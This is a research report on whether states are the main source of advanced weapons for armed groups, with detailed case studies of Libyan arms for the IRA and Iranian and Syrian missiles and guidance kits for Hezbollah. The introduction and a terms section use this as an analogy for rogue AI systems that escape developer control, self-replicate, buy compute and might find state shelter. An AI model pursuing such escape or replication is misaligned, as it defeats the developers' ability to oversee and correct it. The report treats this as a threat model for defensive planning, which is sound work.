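# State sponsorship as the main source of advanced weapons held by non-state groups

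## What is an advanced weapon, and how can an armed group get one?

Most rebel, insurgent and terrorist groups fight with rifles, machine guns, mortars and home-made bombs. A few have had weapons that normally belong to armies. The Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland had Semtex, a military plastic explosive, from Libya; Hezbollah in Lebanon has guided missiles; the Houthis in Yemen fire ballistic missiles at targets far outside the country. All three had help from a foreign state, and cases like these have led to the general claim that armed groups make their largest gains in weaponry when a state helps them.

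*From Under Their Noses* (Jackson 2010), a study of conflicts around the world, is evidence against the claim. It concluded that most rebel groups get their weapons and ammunition from government stocks, through theft, ambush and corruption. Jackson argues that rebels prefer this nearby source partly because importing arms takes money and sponsorship. But a finding about most weapons is largely about rifles and cartridges, so it could be correct even if state sponsors are the main source of advanced weapons.

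Whether armed groups get their advanced weapons mainly from states also matters to people who worry about AI systems escaping their developers' control. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) treats a powerful rogue AI as a possible new class of threat actor, and as a blind spot for defence planners, whose doctrines deal with states and groups of humans. Such a system would need computers, which have to be on some government's territory, so a government willing to shelter it could give it a safe place to run that it would struggle to find alone. Armed groups have sought that sort of help from states for decades. If states are nearly the only source of these groups' big gains in weaponry, watching and deterring a few governments would do much to prevent such gains, but it would do far less if groups gain as much through theft and their own workshops.

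### Who counts as an armed group, and who as a sponsor

An armed group is an organisation that uses organised violence and is not part of a recognised state's forces. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), whose lists of conflicts underlie much of the statistical work on civil wars, has a similar definition: a non-governmental group that has announced a name and uses armed force. But UCDP counts whichever party controls the capital as the government. Read literally, that rule would make the Houthis, who have held Sanaa since 2014, a government at about the point when their arsenal becomes relevant to this report. Recognition by other states is the better test when the question is who armed a group.

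*Trends in Outside Support for Insurgent Movements* (Byman, Chalk and colleagues, 2001), a survey from the research institute RAND, covers a narrower set of groups. It uses the definition in a 1980s CIA pamphlet, under which insurgents are trying to control territory, so it excludes criminal gangs, vigilante militias and the Basque separatists of ETA, who relied almost entirely on terrorism. With few exceptions, it also includes only conflicts that killed more than 1,000 people. Its figures therefore describe the bigger and more ambitious armed groups.

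A sponsor is a state that knowingly gives an armed group weapons, parts, training, money or shelter. A government that is too weak to keep a group out is not a sponsor. The Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan, for example, had a refuge in Tajikistan because, as Byman and colleagues explain, the Tajik government did not control its own borders. UCDP uses a wider notion of "supporter", which includes organisations as well as governments and excludes only individuals. Help from one armed group to another needs a separate heading here because this report's claim is about states.

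### The trap in the word "advanced"

If an advanced weapon is defined as one that only a state can make, then every advanced weapon held by a rebel group was, by definition, made by a state. A rocket that rebels build themselves would not count, whatever its range. This definition would not by itself prove that states help armed groups, since a group can also steal a missile. But it would rule out in advance one of the main ways the claim could be false, which is that armed groups make advanced weapons themselves.

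An advanced weapon is one whose range, accuracy or power exceeds that of small arms and ordinary improvised bombs, whoever made it. This definition includes a home-made drone that flies 100 kilometres to a chosen building but excludes a rifle from a state arsenal. The word "ordinary" leaves some room for dispute, because a truck full of fertiliser explosive can do more damage than many missiles, but evidence about a weapon's performance can settle such disputes.

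Pamp, Mehltretter and colleagues (2025) classify rebel weapons in roughly this way in their Rebels' Armament Dataset, which covers about 270 groups between 1989 and 2020. *Rebels' Armament Dataset (RAD) Codebook* (Mehltretter, Thurner and colleagues 2024) sorts the weapons into small arms, light weapons, explosives, major conventional weapons and a residual class. "Major" means tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, aircraft, ships and air defences too heavy to carry. The scheme is not circular, because it does not classify weapons by manufacturer, but it is coarse. Drones share a category with helicopters and transport planes, so a group could go from small quadcopters to drones that can cross a country without changing category. Ballistic missiles have no category of their own, and shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles are classed as light weapons, along with rocket-propelled grenades.

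The important step is a capability leap, which is a group's first use of a kind of weapon that lets it hit targets it could not hit before. For fighters who have only rifles, the first guided anti-tank missile is a leap because it lets them destroy tanks. Later missiles of the same kind are not leaps, although they may do more to help the group win the war.

Dating the leap by first use is practical because outsiders can usually date an attack but seldom a secret delivery. Mehltretter and colleagues' evidence rarely showed how long a group had held a weapon, so they assumed five years and spread each finding over a window of that length. Dating by first use misses any weapon that a group has not yet fired, whether because the group is holding it in reserve or because a sponsor forbids its use.

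### Five routes

In a transfer, a sponsor deliberately gives an armed group weapons, parts or knowledge. Libya's shipments to the Provisional IRA are a clear example, because a government chose the recipient and sent the weapons.

Leakage is the opposite as far as the state's wishes go. Weapons leave its stocks against its will, through capture, theft, corruption or collapse. In the week of 28 July 2013 several Syrian rebel units fought together to take three government arms depots near the town of Yabroud, in the countryside around Damascus. RANE's *Syrian Civil War Update: Rebels Rely on Regime Weapons* (2013) describes videos from a few days later in which the rebels captured hundreds of anti-tank guided missiles. Among them was the Russian Kornet, which could penetrate any armoured vehicle the Syrian government had. These were advanced weapons by any reasonable standard, and they came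 from the enemy's own stores. (Whether the haul was also a leap depends on whether those units had fired such missiles before.)

Whether a weapon was transferred or leaked depends on the government's intentions, which are hard to determine. For example, an officer who sells missiles from a depot may be stealing them or following orders.

Groups with money can also buy weapons. During El Salvador's civil war, according to Byman and colleagues, the guerrillas used weapons that they had captured from the army, bought on the black market or bartered for with East European or African countries. They cite a 1998 estimate that the illicit world trade in assault rifles, machine guns, shoulder-fired missiles and similar arms was worth 2 to 10 billion dollars a year. Barter with a government is close to a transfer, since the government may well know who the customer is. The difference is whether the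 state wanted the group to have the weapons or only wanted something in return.

Own production covers weapons that a group makes itself, even if the parts or design came from abroad. A careless definition of "advanced" would exclude the mortars and rockets that the Islamic State's workshops in Iraq and Syria made in large numbers. This route can overlap with transfer. A group that assembles a drone from a kit supplied by a foreign state is both making a weapon and receiving state help, so a count that allows only one route per weapon will miss one of the two.

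Finally, one armed group can train another. *External support in armed conflicts* (Meier, Karlén and colleagues, 2021) mentions the Kurdish fighters of Rojava, in northern Syria, who trained Turkish Kurds. Byman and colleagues add Indian Maoists, who reportedly trained communist insurgents in Nepal, and Hezbollah, which has trained militants across the Muslim world. They note that Hezbollah often did so as Iran's surrogate. In those cases, classifying the training only as help between groups would hide Iran's sponsorship.

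### What a sponsor can give

UCDP separates ten types of external support in its data for 1975 to 2017, including troops, weapons, logistics, training, funding, intelligence and access to territory. For advanced weapons, it is useful to divide the "weapons" category further, because a group that received finished missiles is in quite a different position from one that received missile parts when the sponsor ends its support.

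| What the sponsor gives | What the group must still do | What the group keeps if the sponsor stops |
|---|---|---|
| Finished weapons | Store, aim and fire them | The stock in hand, until it runs out |
| Kits (a complete set of components) | Assemble and test them | Finished weapons and some skill in assembly |
| Parts, such as engines or guidance units | Make or buy everything else | A workshop in need of a new supplier |
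| Know-how | Find materials, tools and people | The knowledge |
| Money | Find a seller | Whatever it has already bought |
| Territory | Get the weapons by some other route | Nothing, unless it has another refuge |

Know-how transfer means teaching a group to assemble, make or operate a weapon, rather than giving it one. It is the only kind of support that a sponsor cannot take back or let run out. Byman and colleagues think outside training matters most early in an insurgency and for unusual equipment such as shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, and that the most effective groups go on to teach themselves. A sponsor can, however, take back the use of territory. The PKK, the Kurdish movement fighting Turkey, did well while it had sanctuaries in Syria and in Syrian-controlled Lebanon, and Byman and colleagues think the withdrawal of Syrian support played a major part in its later collapse.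 Money is probably the easiest kind of support to replace. Byman and colleagues report estimates that the Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka took in 48 to 72 million dollars a year from fundraising, legitimate businesses and crime.

Byman and colleagues rank safe haven, money, political backing and direct intervention by the sponsor's own army as critical forms of state support. They rate training and weapons as merely "valuable", because insurgents can often buy or steal the arms they need. That judgement is based on small arms, which they call the defining technology of any insurgency, and they make an exception for equipment that local dealers do not have. Ballistic missiles normally fall under this exception, so the lower rating for weapons does little to undermine the claim that states are the main source of advanced ones.

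They judged that state support was significant or critical for 44 of 74 insurgencies active since 1991. Such support can be a camp across the border or a friendly vote at the United Nations, so the count does not show how many of the 44 received weapons from a state, let alone advanced ones.

### "Iranian-made", "Iranian-designed", "assembled in Yemen from Iranian parts"

Descriptions of Houthi weapons slide easily between these three phrases, and each supports a different conclusion.

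The label "Iranian-made" identifies where a weapon was produced, but not how an armed group got it. The missiles in the depots at Yabroud, for example, included French-made MILANs and Russian-made models. Their origin does not show that France or Russia armed the rebels, who took the missiles from the Syrian government. To show that Iran supplied an Iranian-made weapon, an investigator needs further evidence, such as a ship found with the cargo aboard, a production date too recent for old stock, or a type of weapon that no army in the region possessed.

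A weapon described as "Iranian-designed" may not have come from Iran. A group can get a design from drawings or from an engineer who knows it, and can sometimes work one out by taking a captured weapon apart. If a local workshop made the weapon itself, Iran need have provided no more than know-how, and intercepting ships will do little to stop production.

When a weapon is "assembled in Yemen from Iranian parts", both sides contribute, and how much the group relies on Iran depends on which parts Iran supplies. Engines and guidance units are hard to make, while a body of sheet metal or fibreglass is not. If the hard parts come only from Iran, Tehran can stop production by withholding them. If they are commercial goods that anyone can order, "Iranian" means little more than that Iran shipped them last, and the group could buy them itself.

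The claim is about what state help causes, so each case should be tested by considering what the group would have had without that help. The large datasets can't be used for this. Mehltretter and colleagues separate the evidence into battlefield capture, losses after a state's collapse, leakage from stockpiles, and transfers, but for transfers the published file lists only "potential" origins, and no variable separates a finished import from a local copy. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from detailed histories of single groups.

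### Four terms from AI

The comparison with escaped AI systems requires some additional terms. Model weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model; anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Compute means the specialised chips, and the power to run them, that developers use to train and operate AI models. A rogue AI population consists of copies of an AI system that run and sustain themselves outside any human's control. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) discussed copies that proliferate in this way, and set a threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation" that includes using money to obtain more computing power. The threshold does not require that a system be able to steal its own weights, because it is meant to cover cases in which people have already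 leaked or stolen them. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* is an invented scenario on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. In it, the first rogue AIs appear in mid-2026 after the open release of capable models, so they start from a free download and have no sponsor. They grow to about 100,000 running copies by November, though the scenario's numbers are guesses, not evidence.

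## What did Libya give the Provisional IRA, and what did it change?

The Provisional IRA fought from 1969 to 1997 to end British rule in Northern Ireland. Muammar Gaddafi's Libya sent it one load of weapons in 1973 and four more in 1985 and 1986, and French customs seized a sixth in October 1987. The IRA also made and bought its own weapons throughout the conflict. Because it used both these and the Libyan weapons against the same enemy, the case is unusually good for testing what a sponsor adds.

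### Six shiploads

Much of the evidence comes from Libya itself. In 1992 Gaddafi was under sanctions over the Lockerbie airliner bombing and wanted better relations with Britain. *Extent of Libyan backing for IRA 'shocked' British*, by McCullagh, McMorrow and McCarthy, describes two secret meetings that year, in Geneva and Cairo, at which Libyan officials told British officials what Libya had given the IRA. The British passed the details to Dublin. They suspected that the Libyans were admitting only what London already knew, but judged the information generally sound.

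By this account, contact began in 1973 through the Soviet Union and led to a shipment that March aboard the Claudia. The Irish navy stopped the ship off County Waterford and seized about five tonnes of arms. Libya also gave the IRA cash until 1975, and contact lapsed in 1976.

The date of the renewal is less certain. The Libyans say it came in 1984, when an official at their London embassy shot a police officer dead and Britain expelled their diplomats. *'Positive Neutrality'* (Haverty, 2018), an article in a student history journal, cites police sources for contacts as early as 1981, during the hunger strike in which ten republican prisoners died. Both dates could be right, since Haverty thinks the talks produced an agreement on weapons only by 1984. The American air raid on Libya in April 1986, which used bases in Britain, can't have started the supply, because two loads had already landed,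 though the two largest came later.

To carry the weapons, the IRA hired Adrian Hopkins, who had a boat, a bankrupt travel company and no known republican links. He sailed to Malta with a few IRA members, met Libya's representatives there and brought the cargo back to the south-east coast of Ireland. The loads grew quickly. According to Haverty, the August 1985 load included 70 Kalashnikov rifles and seven rockets, and the October load had 100 rifles and ten machine guns. The July 1986 load weighed 14 tonnes and included anti-aircraft missiles. In October 1986 about 80 tonnes arrived at once, including more missiles and a tonne of the explosive Semtex. The IRA stored the arms in dumps and purpose-built bunkers across the Irish Republic.

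The sixth ship was the Eksund. In *Eksund*, the Irish diplomat O'Donovan (1987) forwarded the secretary to the government in Dublin a British telex with details of its capture. Libyan troops loaded the ship in Tripoli on 14 October 1987. French customs watched it from the air and seized it near Roscoff, in Brittany, on 30 October. Five Irishmen were aboard, three of them known IRA members. Someone had removed or painted over most of the serial numbers, but some boxes still had the name of Libya's military procurement directorate on them. A crew member revealed under interrogation that four shipments had already got through, according to The Independent's *The links between Libya and the IRA*.

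Few transfers to an armed group are this well documented. Investigators identified the ship, the port and the troops who loaded it, and five years later the Libyan government admitted its role.

### How much arrived?

The Irish police's 1992 inventory covers the five earlier shipments. Several lists of the Eksund's cargo exist, and they disagree. One is in the British telex, and another is in a British briefing on file in Dublin, the Department of Foreign Affairs' *Libyan Arms Supplies to the Provisional IRA (PIRA)*. Two amateur historians, Bleakley and Sullivan (2023), give a third in *The Eksund and IRAs War Making Capacity*. They found a different inventory in almost every book and newspaper they consulted.

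| | Delivered 1973–86 (Irish police) | Aboard the Eksund (British accounts) | Aboard the Eksund (Bleakley and Sullivan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalashnikov rifles | 1,450 | about 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Machine guns | 66 | 17 heavy, others uncounted | 10 heavy, 10 general-purpose |
| Semtex | 5,800 kg | 2 tonnes | 2 tonnes |
| Anti-aircraft missiles | 10 | 20 | 9 |
| Rocket-propelled grenade launchers | 36 | some | 10 |
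| Flamethrowers | 10 | none listed | some |
| Army mortars | none listed | some | 12 |
| 106 mm recoilless rifles (light anti-tank guns) | none listed | none listed | some |
| Rounds of ammunition | almost 1.5 million | over 1 million | 1 million |

Sources also disagree on the total weight of the Eksund's cargo. Both British documents put it at about 120 tonnes. The Irish Department of Foreign Affairs' briefing note *Libya and the Provisional IRA* (1991) gives 150 tonnes, in a passage about the evidence at the Paris trial over the shipment. The telex's figure of 120 was an early estimate, made before anyone had finished a full inventory, so 150 may be more accurate, although the later British briefing still used 120.

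Estimates for the earlier loads are less reliable. The British briefing put the four landings of 1985 and 1986 at about 100 tonnes together, which fits the figures for the individual cargoes. But the telex valued the Eksund's arms at 5 million dollars and all five loads at 55 million. At the Eksund's price per ton, 55 million dollars would have bought more than 1,300 tons, far more than the other estimates. Haverty says in one place that the Eksund carried twice as much as the earlier shipments combined, and in another that it carried half as much.

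Libya's cash surprised the British more than its weapons did. McCullagh and colleagues found that Libya paid the IRA $12,655,863 in 1973–75, 1985–86 and 1988–90 without using a bank account. Libya's weapons supply ended in 1987, the year Haverty gives for the end of its direct involvement, but its payments resumed in 1988, after the Eksund's capture.

### What Semtex offered

Semtex came from Czechoslovakia, which exported it to Libya in large quantities. The IRA already had explosives, mostly mixtures based on fertiliser, but Semtex was much more powerful for its weight, so a bomb could be small. It had no smell and was hard to detect. It was also dependable, and a small amount could act as a booster that made a large home-made bomb less likely to fail. A British general told The Independent that "the thing that has made the single biggest difference to them is the Semtex", and he ranked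 it above the anti-aircraft missiles.

The IRA needed little Semtex at a time. According to the British briefing, over 170 attacks in Northern Ireland used just over 400 kg in total, or less than 2.5 kg each. At that rate, the 5,800 kg in the police inventory would have been enough for more than 2,000 attacks. Police seized 85 kg in the north of England and 110 kg in a car in Brussels, among other finds, but total use and seizures came to little more than a tonne by about the end of 1988, according to the Department of Foreign Affairs file. In 1991 the Irish government still thought that Libyan weapons and explosives were sustaining the IRA's campaign. More than two decades after the deliveries, dissident republicans used a little Semtex in an unsuccessful rocket attack on police. The stock outlasted the IRA's campaign, although finished goods normally run out when a sponsor stops sending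 them.

It is less clear whether Semtex gave the IRA a capability leap. CAIN, Ulster University's online archive about the conflict, lists four people killed between January and September 1986 by bombs fixed to vehicles, which became one of the best-known uses of Semtex, before the cargo with the tonne of Semtex landed. A better candidate is a small hand-thrown bomb that, according to The Independent, could pierce even heavily armoured vehicles.

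### Did the IRA kill more people afterwards?

The *Sutton Index of Deaths* lists the deaths from the conflict between July 1969 and the end of 2001, with the organisation responsible for each. The IRA killed 37 people in 1986, by a count of the entries, and 57 in 1987, by a count of the CAIN list for that year. The Independent gives almost the same figures, 37 and 58, adds 66 for 1988, and presents them as a measure of the Libyan weapons' effect.

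The rise in deaths looks less like an effect of Semtex if shootings and bombings are counted separately. IRA gunmen killed 21 people in 1986 and 33 in 1987. Explosives killed 16 people in 1986 and 24 in 1987, but a single bomb at a Remembrance Day ceremony in Enniskillen in November 1987 killed 12 of the 24. Without Enniskillen, deaths from explosives would have fallen from 16 to 12, and three of the remaining 12 were IRA members whose own bombs went off early.

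Libyan rifles may explain part of the increase in shootings. The Independent reports that before they arrived, rifles were so scarce that the IRA cancelled attacks rather than risk losing them. But many of the victims in 1987 were off-duty soldiers or policemen shot at home, at work or in their cars. The IRA had already been killing people this way for years and could have continued without the thousand new rifles.

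The rise looks even smaller in a longer series of police estimates of killings in Northern Ireland, which the British government published in Hansard's *HL Deb 26 January 1989 vol 503 c868WA* (1989). The estimates cover all republican groups, of which the IRA was by far the largest, and the loyalist groups that opposed them.

| Year | Killed by republicans | Killed by loyalists |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 53 | 13 |
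| 1981 | 69 | 12 |
| 1982 | 71 | 13 |
| 1983 | 54 | 7 |
| 1984 | 40 | 7 |
| 1985 | 42 | 5 |
| 1986 | 41 | 14 |
| 1987 | 69 | 11 |
| 1988 | 62 | 22 |

Republican groups killed an average of 41 people a year in 1984–86 and about 65 in 1987–88. But they had also killed about 64 a year in 1980–82, before any of the new weapons arrived, so the Libyan arms coincided with a return to the level of the early 1980s. The IRA also wasn't responsible for all of the increase in 1987, since about eight people died in Northern Ireland that year in a feud between two smaller republican groups.

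The increase in deaths may also have had other causes. Deaths from the conflict as a whole began to rise after Britain and Ireland signed the Anglo-Irish Agreement in November 1985, according to CAIN's *Violence in Northern Ireland, 1969*. Loyalists, whom Libya did not arm, killed 5 people in 1985 and 22 in 1988. The increase also did not last. In Sutton's *Year of the death*, deaths caused by all groups rose from 61 in 1986 to 104 in 1988, then fell to 76 in 1989, when the IRA still had tonnes of Semtex. In 1972, long before the large shipments, the total was 480.

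Against this, Haverty cites a 1990 report in the Irish Times that Libyan weapons had been involved in most of the 230 deaths since the first of them landed. That is probably correct, but it shows only which weapons the IRA chose to use. The IRA had been killing people with other weapons and could have continued to do so. I think the shipments raised the number of deaths somewhat in 1987 and 1988, but annual totals can't establish by how much. Death totals also leave out some of the cost, such as the 126 million pounds the Ministry of Defence spent on security at bases in Britain and Germany because of the IRA's offensive there.

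### The anti-aircraft missiles

The most advanced weapon Libya sent was the SAM-7, a shoulder-fired, heat-seeking missile. The British Army supplied its outposts in the border areas of Northern Ireland almost entirely by helicopter, so a missile that could shoot down helicopters might have made some of those outposts very hard to keep.

The IRA had these missiles by 1986 but, as Bleakley and Sullivan recount, did not fire one at a helicopter until July 1991. The missile failed to lock on and hit the ground harmlessly. Bleakley and Sullivan attribute the failure to either a technical fault or poor training. The IRA claimed it had fired a rocket-propelled grenade, and it never tried again. The British had also had plenty of time to prepare. A leaked intelligence document had raised the possibility of IRA missiles in 1978, and a British pilot said the following year that countermeasures had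 been available for six or seven years.

Heavy machine guns achieved more than the missiles. The IRA had perhaps two before the Libyan deliveries and 26 afterwards. In June 1988 two such guns forced a helicopter to crash-land near the border, an attack that the British briefing attributes to Libyan arms. The flamethrowers were nearly as disappointing as the missiles. The IRA used them once, against a border base near Rosslea in December 1989, and then put them back in storage.

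A lack of training may be part of the reason. Libya trained some IRA members, and in 1992 it gave the British a list of names, most of which turned out to be aliases. But Bleakley and Sullivan believe only a handful went, to learn to use particular weapons. A heat-seeking missile takes more skill to operate than a rifle, and the IRA could not practise with its ten missiles because it had no way to replace them.

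### What the IRA made itself

The IRA's own mortars were poor weapons for a long time. Wikipedia's *1985 Newry mortar attack* lists 71 mortar attacks between 1973 and early 1978, none of which directly killed a soldier or police officer. On 28 February 1985, six months before the first of the new Libyan cargoes arrived, the IRA fired mortars from a lorry at the police station in Newry. One bomb hit a temporary hut and killed nine officers, according to an official log in the Northern Ireland public record office, PRONI (1985). In response, the government spent heavily on concrete bunkers and reinforced roofs for its bases.

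In 1992 the IRA introduced a much larger mortar, called the "Barrack Buster". In the second part of their article, Bleakley and Sullivan compare it with the 82 mm army mortars on the Eksund. A typical army round contained 0.42 kg of explosive and could travel more than 3 km with fair accuracy. The Barrack Buster's home-made bomb could contain over 100 kg but travelled only about 250 metres, and hitting the target was largely luck. The weapon suited the IRA's way of fighting because a timer fired it after the crew had left, whereas the crew of an army mortar would have had to stay to aim and fire it, then carry it away.

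The IRA had wanted Libya's missiles to shoot down helicopters, but they brought down none. In 1994 it brought down two low-flying helicopters in South Armagh with mortars made in its own workshops. These were probably opportunistic shots at helicopters close to the ground, and a working SAM-7 would have threatened aircraft over a much wider area.

Fertiliser bombs did the most expensive damage of the campaign. In April 1992 one exploded at the Baltic Exchange in the City of London and killed three people. A year later another killed one person in nearby Bishopsgate. Each caused hundreds of millions of pounds in losses. Fertiliser was easy to get in a farming country, and neither attack depended on the guns or missiles from Libya.

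Libyan and home-made weapons overlapped somewhat, because the IRA put Libyan Semtex into its own grenades and mortar bombs and used it to set off larger charges. Semtex probably made the London bombs somewhat more reliable. But the IRA had been setting off large home-made bombs since the early 1970s, so without Semtex it would probably still have had bombs, but more of them would have failed.

The IRA could also buy weapons. From late 1992 to the end of 1993, its snipers killed nine soldiers and police officers with single shots, all but one in South Armagh. The snipers became famous for their powerful .50-calibre Barrett rifles, which the IRA had smuggled from the United States. But three of the fatal attacks in 1993 involved an ordinary 7.62 mm rifle, as Bleakley and Sullivan point out, so the shooters' skill may have mattered as much as the gun.

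### Did losing the Eksund save Britain from an offensive?

The journalist Ed Moloney, in *A Secret History of the IRA*, argues that the Eksund's capture changed the course of the war. As Bleakley and Sullivan summarise him, the IRA was planning a sudden, large offensive modelled on the Tet offensive of 1968, in which Vietnamese communist forces lost many battles but helped turn American opinion against the war. The IRA had kept the earlier Libyan shipments in reserve, and the Eksund's cargo was to supply the attack. It included mortars that could have devastated bases from a safe distance and recoilless rifles that could have sunk a ship in the mouth of Belfast harbour. Moloney also suspects that IRA leaders worked with the British to betray the ship, because an escalation would have wrecked their move towards a political settlement.

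The IRA probably had some plan of this kind. Haverty writes that it intended to create a large "no-go" area and force a British withdrawal by the end of the decade. According to The Independent, however, the leaders seriously considered open battle but decided against it and stepped up their attacks on police and army bases instead.

Bleakley and Sullivan's reply is mainly about quantities. The IRA already had about 1,300 Kalashnikovs, 40 general-purpose machine guns and five tonnes of Semtex, more than it could use at the rate it was fighting. They doubt that an offensive could have depended on having 50 machine guns instead of 40. Only the mortars and recoilless rifles were new, and a dozen mortars would have been too few for the many bases in Northern Ireland. They think the IRA would have used these irreplaceable weapons mostly near the border, where the weapons might have forced the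 army to move checkpoints and abandon some watchtowers.

Bleakley and Sullivan also rely on John Crawley, a former US Marine who joined the IRA and drew up the list of weapon types it wanted from Libya in 1984. Crawley believed that IRA units could have attacked any barracks in the North, using mortars to hit the helicopters and troops that came to help. But he thought this would take professional training, far better planning and a different organisational culture. Bleakley and Sullivan find no evidence that the IRA was attempting any of this in 1987.

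I find the reply convincing about the cargo but less convincing about surprise. Bleakley and Sullivan point out that Irish police had already found Libyan weapons in 1986, so the secret was partly out. But that find was of about 100 rifles, while the capture of the Eksund revealed that four shiploads were hidden in Ireland. According to Haverty, the Irish government then committed 7,500 police and soldiers to a search on both sides of the border. If the IRA had been planning a surprise attack from secret dumps, it would then have had good reason to drop the idea, whatever the dumps held.

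The betrayal theory has much weaker support. French aerial surveillance is consistent with a tip-off from inside the IRA, but it has other possible explanations. According to Haverty, the British and Irish governments had begun to suspect Hopkins's boats of smuggling drugs.

Haverty also thinks the arms helped the movement's politicians more than its soldiers. In 1986 Gerry Adams and Martin McGuinness wanted Sinn Féin, the IRA's political wing, to take seats in the Irish parliament, which republicans had always refused to recognise. The Libyan weapons let them assure militants that the war would go on, and the party voted for the change. If Haverty is right, the leaders got much of what they wanted from the weapons before the IRA had fired most of them. This is plausible, but enough militants must have known about shipments that both governments missed for another year.

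## How did Iran arm Hezbollah and teach Hamas to make rockets?

Hezbollah, a Lebanese Shia party with its own army, grew out of groups that Iran's Revolutionary Guards trained in Lebanon from 1982. The Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces, handle most of the country's dealings with foreign armed groups. Hamas, a Palestinian Islamist movement, was founded in 1987 without Iran's help but accepted it later.

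Libya got only four boatloads of weapons through to the IRA in the 1980s, but Iran could supply Hezbollah for four decades because its ally Syria borders Lebanon. Gaza, where Hamas took power in 2007, lies between Israel, Egypt and the sea, so smugglers could bring in only what fitted through a tunnel. When Egypt closed the tunnels, Hamas had to make more of its rockets itself.

### Missiles by way of Damascus

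Most of Hezbollah's heavy weapons came through Syria. Aircraft carried them from Iran to Damascus, and lorries took them over the border into the Bekaa Valley in eastern Lebanon. The Assad family, which ruled Syria until 2024, allowed this traffic and added weapons from its own factories and depots. The usual label "Iranian-supplied" therefore omits Syria, Hezbollah's second sponsor.

The early deliveries were mostly Katyushas, small unguided rockets. According to Long War Journal's *A greatly expanded arsenal means this is not the Hezbollah of 2006*, when Hezbollah first became a rocket threat in 1983, the Israeli army wanted to push the group 40 km north of the border, out of Katyusha range. Against two later Iranian types, the Zelzal-2 and the Fateh-110 ballistic missile, the army would have had to push it beyond Tripoli, in the far north of Lebanon. In *Hezbollah's Rocket and Missile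 Arsenal*, Tal Beeri of Alma, an Israeli research centre that follows Hezbollah closely, gives the smallest standard artillery rocket a range of 21 km and the Fateh-110 a range of up to 350 km.

Syria may have supplied some of Hezbollah's heaviest weapons. Beeri told the news service JNS that Hezbollah probably had tens of Scud D missiles from Syria, along with Russian-made air defences that its men had learned to operate there. This is one analyst's estimate, and Hezbollah is not known to have fired a Scud in the 2024 war.

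### What was new in 2006?

On 12 July 2006 Hezbollah fighters crossed into Israel and captured two Israeli soldiers, which started a 34-day war. On 14 July a C-802, a Chinese guided anti-ship missile that Iran copies under the name Noor, hit the Israeli corvette Hanit off Beirut and killed four of the crew. This was a capability leap because Hezbollah had never been able to hit a warship at sea before.

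A state almost certainly supplied the missile. Hezbollah had no workshop that could build one, and Lebanon's small navy had none to steal. Israel also claimed that Iranian advisers had helped to fire it, which Iran denied. If they did, the attack is weaker evidence of what Hezbollah could do alone. Surprise also helped, because the ship's missile defences were switched off and Israeli naval officers did not know that Hezbollah had the weapon. Hezbollah hit no other Israeli warship in that war.

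Guided anti-tank missiles are a less clear example, because Hezbollah had already fired older types at Israeli tanks in the 1990s. But the Russian Kornet could get through armour that had stopped most of the older missiles. By most counts Hezbollah hit about 50 tanks in 2006 and penetrated fewer than half of them. Israeli soldiers found Kornet crates with labels that named Syria's defence ministry as the customer. Syria had passed those missiles to Hezbollah, but it lost others of the same type in 2013, when Syrian rebels captured them from government depots at Yabroud.

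Hezbollah's rockets were cruder and far more numerous. *Hezbollah's Missiles and Rockets*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites Israeli sources who put its stock at about 15,000 rockets and missiles before the war. Hezbollah fired nearly 4,000 of them, killing about 40 civilians, or roughly one for every hundred rockets, so accuracy was the obvious thing to improve.

### Kits and workshops

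A Zelzal-2 rocket is more than eight metres long and weighs over three tonnes, so moving one takes a lorry that an enemy can find and bomb. The rockets were already in Lebanon, though, and the kit that turns one into a guided missile fits in a suitcase. *Hezbollah's Iranian Arms*, from the United States Institute of Peace, describes how the kit adds satellite navigation and a guidance system. Engineers can reportedly convert a rocket in two to three hours for 5,000 to 10,000 dollars, so a thousand conversions would cost at most 10 million dollars.

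Israel tried to stop the deliveries in transit. CSIS's *The Escalating Conflict with Hezbollah in Syria* analysed 101 Israeli air strikes in Syria and found that over two-thirds were against missile-related targets. According to USIP, Israel struck Damascus airport in June 2022, closing it for several weeks, because Iran was sending kits in hand baggage on commercial flights.

The number of rockets Hezbollah converted into precision weapons is uncertain. USIP cites a British-Israeli research centre's estimate of 20 to 200 from 2016 to 2019. The Jerusalem Post reported that Alma put Hezbollah's stock at a few thousand precision weapons by 2024. Hezbollah may have sped up its conversions, but the later figure also includes missiles that arrived with guidance already fitted.

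The third stage was to do more of the work in Lebanon. Beeri told JNS of weapons factories in the Bekaa Valley that apparently also made parts for guided missiles. Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, denied in 2019 that it had such factories, then claimed in 2022 that it could convert its own rockets and was making drones. Both statements suited him, since the first came while Israel was threatening to bomb the sites and the second was a boast to deter it.

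Even a successful workshop of this kind would have needed a lot from Iran. In September 2024 Israeli commandos raided an underground missile plant near Masyaf, in Syria, which Israel said Iran had built to supply Hezbollah. The Israeli army said the plant had industrial mixers for solid rocket fuel. Iran would have had less reason to build such a plant in Syria if Hezbollah could already have made large rocket motors in Lebanon. This report counts fitting guidance units in Lebanon as own production, but Iran could have stopped it by sending no more units.

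### Stocks and supply after 2024

Hezbollah began firing at northern Israel on 8 October 2023, the day after Hamas's attack from Gaza. CSIS's *The Coming Conflict with Hezbollah* counts more than 4,400 violent incidents between the two sides in the months that followed, and describes Hezbollah firing anti-tank missiles from concealed sites. In September 2024 Israel blew up thousands of Hezbollah's pagers and radios, killed Nasrallah and many commanders, and bombed the group's depots. On 25 September Hezbollah fired a ballistic missile at Tel Aviv for the first time, and Israel shot it down.

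A month later Israel's defence minister, Yoav Gallant, estimated that about 20 per cent of the rockets and missiles remained. Estimates of the original stock ranged from 75,000 to 200,000, so that could mean anywhere from 15,000 to 40,000 weapons.

Israel and Hezbollah agreed a ceasefire in November 2024, and on 8 December Syrian rebels took Damascus. Within a week Hezbollah's new leader, Naim Qassem, admitted that the supply route through Syria was gone. Hezbollah had not caused the loss, and it could do little to restore the route because the rebels now in power had fought against it in the civil war.

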